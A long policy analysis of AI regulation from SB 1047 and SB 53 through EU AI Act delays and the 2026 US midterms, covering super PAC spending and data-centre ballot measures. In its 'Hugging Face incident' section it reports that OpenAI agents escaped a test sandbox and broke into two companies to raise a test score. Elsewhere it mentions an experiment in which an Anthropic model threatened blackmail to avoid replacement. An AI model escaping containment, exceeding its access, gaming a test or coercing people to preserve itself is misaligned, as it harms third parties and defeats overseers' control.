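Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener.

The table compares the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor in 2024 with its successor. The description of the successor comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

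| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Before training | A safety plan, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Release | Illegal if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal once the developer publishes a report on the model |
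| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | A new nine-member board that would approve regulations | A state department that advises the legislature |

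The penalties differ most for expensive models. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first serious violation and $300 million for a second. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million whatever the model cost, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the law's top tier. A penalty that small is unlikely to deter a developer that expects to gain far more by racing.

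SB 53 makes one kind of voluntary commitment enforceable. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. But it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore publicly drop a promise like Anthropic's pledge to pause without breaking this law.

The supporters and opponents differed between the two years. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed it. Fortune (2024) lists several leading Democrats among the opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The bill's supporters included Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and Anthropic, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *AI safety bill passes California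 Legislature* (2024), though Anthropic's support was cautious and came only after amendments. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill.

The public seems to have supported SB 1047, so the bill probably did not fail for lack of public support. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* cites an April 2024 survey in which most Californians supported it. The think tank that ran the survey favours regulation, so the survey's wording may have increased the support it found, but other polls have also found large majorities for AI safety rules.

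In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the campaigners' main premise, that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public false confidence. He also wanted rules based on firmer evidence, and asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on the subject.

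The objection about size poorly explains Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53. That bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it added a revenue threshold that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade bodies criticised on much the same grounds. The objection about evidence explains the decision better, because the working group recommended transparency and incident reports, which would give the state more information before it imposed anything stricter.

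Industry objections shaped the details at least as much as the expert report did. The working group had also stressed independent evaluation, and Wiener's bill once required outside audits from 2030. The committee's analysis lists that requirement among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and kept companies' risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

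The bill gained supporters as it shrank. About 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including California's main union federation, children's charities, AI safety groups and Anthropic. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called the new law a positive step. Industry trade bodies still opposed the bill. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did, and would keep competition from pushing companies to disclose less.

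This resembles Trumbull's legitimacy coalitions, in which a weak interest wins with help from part of the industry. It also fits Stigler, because the law costs the largest developers little. The expert report gives some support to theories that emphasise understanding, since the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits it as the basis of the law. Public opinion had been favourable in both years, but SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous model.

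### The Senate vote and the executive order

SB 53 would have been much less useful if Congress had first stopped states from enforcing AI laws, as it nearly did. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced such laws risked losing federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Blocking state AI laws was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and White House advisers supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill*, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

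The moratorium's opponents were well organised, so its defeat was not simply a diffuse public's victory over a concentrated industry. The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. These officials had staff, lawyers and easy access to senators, and they were defending their own authority.

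The opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during the overnight session, and she joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole provision. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once its defeat was clear, senators had little reason to vote for it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.

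The senators mostly talked about more immediate harms. Republican dissenters cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, mentioned robocalls and deepfakes in the Senate Commerce Committee's statement on the vote. Yet the vote also left California free to pass a law on catastrophic risk three months later. This is one of the better examples of what the Seismic Foundation hopes for, that a campaign on everyday concerns will also help with catastrophic risk.

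The companies and the White House kept pushing for preemption. In the autumn, Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea after opposition from both parties. On 11 December Trump issued his executive order. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states, including money from a broadband programme, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

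An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only a court or Congress could do that. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected legal hurdles that made the order's full effect uncertain. The order could still discourage states, because a legislature that expects a lawsuit and the loss of a broadband grant has reason to choose a weaker bill, even if it would eventually win in court.

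Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The law firm Moore & Van Allen lists the subjects the draft was to leave to the states: child safety, data centre infrastructure, the states' own use of AI, and others to be decided. The list did not include catastrophic risk. Child safety had been one of Blackburn's main reasons for opposing the moratorium. Senators who cared mainly about children could support preemption on these terms, which would split the coalition that had protected SB 53.

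Congress had not done so by October 2026. The Senate's vote had therefore protected state laws for more than a year, but the industry could make the same request again in another bill. Olson would expect this of a group with money and permanent staff, while its opponents had to reassemble each time.

### Colorado, Illinois and New York

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, before either California bill reached that state's governor. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision, so in August 2025 they postponed the start to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 they weakened the law.

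Trump's order had criticised Colorado's law, claiming that it might force AI models to give false answers. But business groups and the governor had been pressing for changes long before the order, so federal pressure was at most one cause. The law's timetable also helped its opponents, who could ask for a delay as each start date approached and then use the extra time to ask for more.

Illinois passed a requirement for outside audits in 2026, the provision that California had removed from SB 53. Two differences may explain why Illinois went further while Colorado retreated. First, Colorado's duties covered banks, employers and hospitals as well as developers, so they created opponents in nearly every industry. A rule on audits of large AI developers affects few companies, some of which were already starting to let evaluators in. Second, independent safety tests had support in both parties,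 while discrimination had become a party issue, and Trump's order treated rules against it as a form of ideological bias.

If this explanation is right, having few firms in an industry helps them organise but can also help reformers, who have fewer opponents to win over. If one large firm breaks with the others and accepts a rule, it weakens their claim that the rule is unworkable. The comparison can't test this properly, because the two laws dealt with different harms and the two states differ in many other ways.

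New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in June 2025. The bill required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In September, the California committee noted that it was tougher than SB 53 in some respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text closer to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

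Trump's order did not stop New York from enacting its law, although California's SB 53 probably made that law easier to sign, since companies would already have to meet similar requirements there. In both states, the legislature was more willing than the governor to bind the companies. Lobbyists who lose in both chambers can still succeed by persuading the governor, and Newsom and Hochul each had a large technology or finance industry to consider. Campaigners who measure progress by legislative votes can therefore overestimate how close they are to a strong law.

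### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union's AI Act shows that a binding rule can be delayed even after it becomes law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and all four open letters, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Companies were originally due to start complying with most of these duties on 2 August 2026.

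In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to delay the rules for two years. The companies had an interest in delay, but they also had a practical argument, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. That November the Commission proposed a postponement as part of the digital omnibus, the package that would also relax the duty to train staff in AI.

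The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The original duties would have applied if legislators had done nothing, so companies and ministers who wanted a delay had to get a new law passed before the deadline.

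Companies that expected to comply in August 2026 gained more than a year in which fines could not deter them because the rules did not yet apply, and they may now doubt the new dates too. Even so, a postponed statute is harder to escape than a voluntary commitment. The European institutions needed eight months and a formal vote to change their statute, whereas Anthropic could replace its safety policy by its own decision.

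The same package also tightened the law by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and some children, and the scandal had spread across Europe. This visible incident with identifiable victims led to a new prohibition within months, while the duties on hiring and credit, where a rejected applicant may never learn that a machine was involved, were delayed by more than a year.

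The delay did not affect the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are the part of the Act most relevant to existential risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the most serious loss of control over AI agents known at the time. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

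This was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense. The agents had pursued a goal in a way nobody intended and got past the controls meant to contain them, which researchers had been warning about. But nobody was hurt, and the public could not see the damage as it could see a dead bird or contaminated milk.

The incident also exposed a gap in California's new law. SB 53 makes companies report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and were taking a test, so the company could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report. The vetoed SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. They included a covered model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical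 failure of technical controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that this definition didn't apply to its agents.

Officials reacted quickly, but mostly without new laws. Within about ten weeks, the FTC was investigating the industry under its existing powers and six companies had signed the White House accord. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early October. The European delay took effect six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had settled the text before they could have known about the incident.

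Ten weeks is too short to conclude that the incident had no effect on legislation. Wiener took about 19 months to get from introducing SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. Most American state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by late July, and California's ended on 31 August. The 2027 sessions will provide better evidence of whether the incident affected legislation.

An earlier series of events suggests that AI incidents can speed up a law when a bill is ready. Several families had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI. That October Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. A state senator had introduced the bill in January, after an earlier death, so campaigners already had a bill when the lawsuit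 made headlines. This is close to what Kingdon would predict, and the harm was again easy to understand.

### What warnings contributed

The table sets out what came before the main decisions. An event's appearance in a row means only that it came first.

| Decision | Warnings | Incidents | Organised pressure or legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Open letters in March and May | None comparable | Companies had already made voluntary commitments |
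| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Support from Hinton and Bengio | None comparable | Most large developers and several leading Democrats opposed the bill |
| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | Mainly about children, deepfakes and jobs | Deepfakes and robocalls | State officials against large technology companies |
| Signing of SB 53, September 2025 | Expert report in June | Suicides linked to chatbots | Anthropic, unions and children's groups for it; trade bodies against |
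| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | Superintelligence statement in October | None that favoured it | Technology companies wanted preemption |
| EU delay, July 2026 | Years of expert debate over the Act | Grok images, which led to a separate ban | Companies' letter; deadline of 2 August |

The best evidence that warnings influenced legislation is that California and New York passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before any AI catastrophe. Legislators in 2025 had laboratory tests and experts' arguments to consider but no incident as serious as the Hugging Face one, which suggests that incidents are not the only cause of AI laws. Newsom's veto message is also evidence, because he agreed that the danger called for regulation when he could have dismissed it.

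The California committee cited the extinction statement of May 2023 when it explained to legislators why loss of control was a concern. It also cited several experiments, including one in which an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The citation of the statement shows that a public warning had reached the people who write and vote on bills. It doesn't prove that the statement changed a vote, and the committee's staff may have wanted impressive names for a case they already accepted.

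Warnings did much less to preserve strict provisions. California dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, its annual audits and its large penalties, and New York dropped most of its fines. These changes came after companies and trade bodies objected, while support among experts and the public stayed fairly constant. Opponents could accept the warnings and still oppose the rules. CalChamber, the Californian business lobby, thanked Newsom for the veto and in the same statement called efforts to promote AI safety critical.

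Warnings and organised groups have also worked together. The Center for AI Safety began with a sentence that anyone could sign, then helped to sponsor SB 1047 and hire people to argue for it. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had moved AI safety to the front of a national movement. Campaigners who have just lost tend to make such claims, but two of the three groups went on to sponsor SB 53, which California passed within a year of the veto.

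Public persuasion therefore seems to have helped most by putting catastrophic risk on the agenda and getting a bill written. How much of the bill survived depended more on the governor and on which companies accepted it. The same proposals may now be considered again, since the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act resemble parts of SB 1047, which legislators wrote two years before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If Congress or a state adopts the stricter provisions despite objections from the companies that defeated them in 2024, the break-in will probably be a major reason, and the earlier campaign will have helped by having the text ready.

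## Money, votes and data centres in the 2026 US elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, a little over three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Most people had told pollsters that they wanted AI regulated, but an election is a harder test of that concern because voters have one vote in each contest and must weigh AI against everything else the candidates stand for. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI's effect on the result is harder to establish, partly because AI companies and their investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the argument over regulation.

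### Two networks of AI money

Much of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks focused on AI, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

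Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit associated with Public First, but barred it from spending the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that covers a group's non-election costs can free other donors' money for campaigning. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit, which counted the results a few days after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
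|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

These totals are not strictly comparable with other counts. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. Her count would not include, for example, the roughly $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

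Transfers between committees can also inflate spending totals. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* points out that $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding those transfers to what the other committees spent on advertising counts the same money twice.

### Why win rates are a poor measure

On these figures, at least 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, against 59% of Public First's. But a super PAC can have a high win rate without changing the result of any race if it backs likely winners. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance, it can expect about 41 of the 48 to win without its help (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 41.2). These odds are invented, but the network did spend mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge (2026),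 in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls giving small sums to near-certain winners a "back the winners" strategy. The money can buy or reward loyalty, and it also improves a committee's win record.

A low success rate can be just as misleading. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows that 3% of the $345 million that SLF PAC, a Republican group, spent on decided general-election races backed the winner, compared with 100% of the $282 million spent by WinSenate, a Democratic group. Democrats won nearly everywhere the two groups spent money, so the gap doesn't mean that WinSenate's advertisements were more than 30 times as good.

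Some reports of the industry's defeat also grouped AI super PACs with cryptocurrency ones. By the morning after the election, White had found the two industries' super PACs on the losing side of nine of the twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losers. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race alone, so the total is a poor measure of how the AI committees did.

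The winners' actions in office would be a better measure of influence. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, ended up favouring state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory. Until he votes on legislation, it will be unclear whether he meant a strict law or the light national rulebook the network wants.

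Campaign money can also influence legislators who never receive any. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. If she is right, counting election winners would miss part of the group's influence, because some legislators would have been too nervous to introduce bills.

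### A primary in New York and a Senate race in South Carolina

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First, which wanted AI regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected regulation. Leading the Future had defeated one of the best-known legislators to have written an AI law, but the winner did not oppose such laws. Other state legislators may still have taken the defeat as a warning.

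Leading the Future won but lost further support from two donors. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after heavy criticism from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Schattschneider would have expected something like this, because the attack drew in employees and donors who had previously stayed out of the dispute. Brockman's withdrawal is also a small example of pressure changing a company executive's decision without legal force.

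In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator, though some counts put the sum nearer $4.1 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Graham received 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

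The June and November contests were of different kinds, so their results do not by themselves show that voters turned against AI money. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have less to tell them apart and advertising can have more effect. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, where it believed it could make candidates better known and influence their positions on AI. It spent only about $10 million on the general election. In November most voters could choose by party, and Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so Graham might have lost regardless of who paid for her advertisements.

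Public First's successes included Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, who took a House seat from a Republican, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won one in San Francisco. Their victories show that politicians can write AI laws and still win elections, but not that the laws win them votes, because Wiener was a well-known Democrat in a strongly Democratic city and Rutinel ran in a very good year for his party.

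### What the exit polls asked

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Together these make up the 56% that politicians and reporters have quoted since. Crowell & Moring say the question covered AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give the same percentages for data centres alone.

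The question measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not which side they were on, so someone who wanted a data centre for the jobs could also have called the subject crucial. The poll's other results suggest that few of the 56% wanted one, because 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. American broadcasters have often shared exit-poll data, so this may not independently confirm NBC's figure. Nazzaro and Frazin name the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' main concerns. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found that voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue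 below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

AI had still become far more salient since the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. It seems to have become an issue on which candidates needed a position, without displacing the economy.

### The votes against data centres

Local ballot measures provide better evidence than the congressional results, because voters could decide about data centres without also choosing a party. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 measures on 3 November went against data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected an extra review for certain industrial projects. Six earlier votes in 2026 also went against data centres.

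Other trackers give slightly different numbers, partly because some results were late. In 13 of the 40 cases, voters rejected a proposal that favoured a data centre, though news reports often describe all these measures as restrictions that voters passed.

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 |
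| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a requirement for voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or terms for talks with a developer | 6 |
| Took the side opposed to data centres in an advisory vote | 9 |

Nine of the results therefore had no legal force. The other 31 did, but often with limits. Many of the bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and the moratoriums last 180 days. State law may protect projects that already have approval, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. It also suggests that existing data centres could charge higher rents because fewer new ones would compete with them. Some owners may therefore benefit from restrictions that their industry opposed, much as Stigler would have expected.

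The campaigns were mostly local. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures, and that 77% of all votes went against data centres. The article traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged pollution from an xAI facility. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said that when he asked people about their problems, utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. Campaigners like him seem to have started from people's existing complaints instead of trying to teach them about a new danger.

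Data Center Resistance, a group that, judging by its name, opposes data centres, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent these campaigns by about 100 to one. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the residents succeeded against better-funded opponents. This seems compatible with Olson's theory, because the burdens of a proposed data centre fall mainly on a few thousand neighbours who know one another and can meet in a school hall. They are more like his small groups than a scattered public. A binding vote also lets everyone else take part in a few minutes.

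Measures were most likely to reach the ballot where a developer had plans and the neighbours were already angry, so a record of 40 out of 41 overstates how uniform opinion is across the country. National polls do, however, find majorities against local data centres.

### Bills, water and advanced AI

A vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote against the AI inside it. In August 2026 researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the reasons people offered in their own words:

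- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of scarce water
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its developers
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills

Local burdens were therefore a much more common reason than AI itself. The 13% would also include people who distrust the companies over jobs or privacy, not only those worried about existential risk. But people answer an open-ended question with what comes to mind first, so some who complained about water may have had deeper worries they didn't mention.

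In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, thinks opposition to data centres reflects fear of losing one's job to AI as well as anger about energy prices. His group benefits if that is true, but his explanation is plausible, since data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see.

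These concerns are easier to tell apart by the remedy each person would accept. A resident worried about bills might withdraw her objection if the developer paid for its own power supply and used less water, but a resident worried about losing control of AI would have no reason to. Moving the project to another state would also satisfy only the first resident, and analysts cited by the Free Press Journal expect some projects to move. Unless restrictions become common enough to make computing power scarce, they will do little to change how companies train frontier models.

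Some people who want to change that have still entered national politics because of the protests. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after a campaign centred on opposition to local data centres, and also called for a pause in AI development. The Seismic Foundation had this route in mind when its message tests favoured nearer harms, but one congressman is a small example.

### How much AI helped the Democrats

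In close races, Democrats behaved as if data centres would win votes. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Sherrod Brown, who took a Senate seat in Ohio from the Republican Jon Husted, called Husted "the face of data centers". Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the subject was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. That warning is better evidence than anything the winners said afterwards, because the committee gained nothing from exaggerating the problem.

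The scale of the Democratic victory makes it hard to isolate any one cause. The party gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and won in places where data centres were not a prominent issue. Voters were also angry about prices and corruption. A national swing of this size would have elected many Democrats who campaigned against data centres even if no voters had cared about that issue.

In the survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 48% of opponents of data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The association between opposing data centres and supporting Democrats remained after the researchers took account of party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But voters who had already decided to support a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres, as Lenz's research would suggest. Most Republicans opposed having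 a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

Texas also suggests that a popular position on data centres was not enough to win. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, then announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his halt a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. Voters may have doubted his late change of position, or they may have wanted a Democrat for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

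Donations are an equally poor measure of what the public achieved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups, including Anthropic's gifts to the side that wants more regulation. Public First's ten winners therefore partly reflect one AI company's success against another's investors. This looks more like one of Trumbull's legitimacy coalitions than the public defeating a united industry on its own.

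Elon Musk spent more than both networks combined, at least $445 million, mostly for Republicans. Many of his candidates lost. He owns an AI company, but he had so many other political interests that those defeats can't count as a vote on AI.

### The FRONTIER Act is rewritten

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million per violation for each day they failed to comply. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, whereas California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

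In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be among those affected. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing.

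After the election, Trahan began to rewrite it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If the federal law required companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, it would override California's normal 15-day deadline, but another state could still require a report within 24 hours.

The rewritten bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Few of the campaigns against data centres had asked for such rules on advanced AI itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

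This is probably the clearest effect of the election on frontier AI policy so far. In June, a Democrat in the minority needed a Republican partner, and her concessions included some of the states' powers. In January her party will control the House timetable, which gives her more bargaining power. Voters who wanted cheaper petrol contributed to that as much as those who feared AI.

### What a divided government can do

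The new majority cannot pass the bill alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority prevent a final vote, so the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Those Republican votes would be harder to get for a version that Obernolte refuses to support.

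After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future made the same point about needing 60 votes. The 41 winners the group backed may be more useful for blocking a bill than for passing one, because opponents need to win at only one stage. But the industry's main request, a law that overrides state laws, must pass the same stages. Both sides' bills can therefore fail in the new Congress, and if it passes nothing, the state laws stay in force.

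Congress has moved faster on data centres than on frontier safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. The vote was procedural, and the bill would also change federal permitting, which may explain some of its support. No frontier safety bill had come as far, which is some evidence for the worry that campaigns about nearer harms lead to laws on those harms rather than on frontier safety.

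Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost a leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer, who ran the closed forums of 2023, has not taken a position. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and help write bills, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer.

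From January, Democratic committee leaders can summon executives and demand documents, and neither a filibuster nor a veto can stop them. They have promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenas could give the public information that companies leave out of their voluntary reports, but they can't make a company change how it trains a model.

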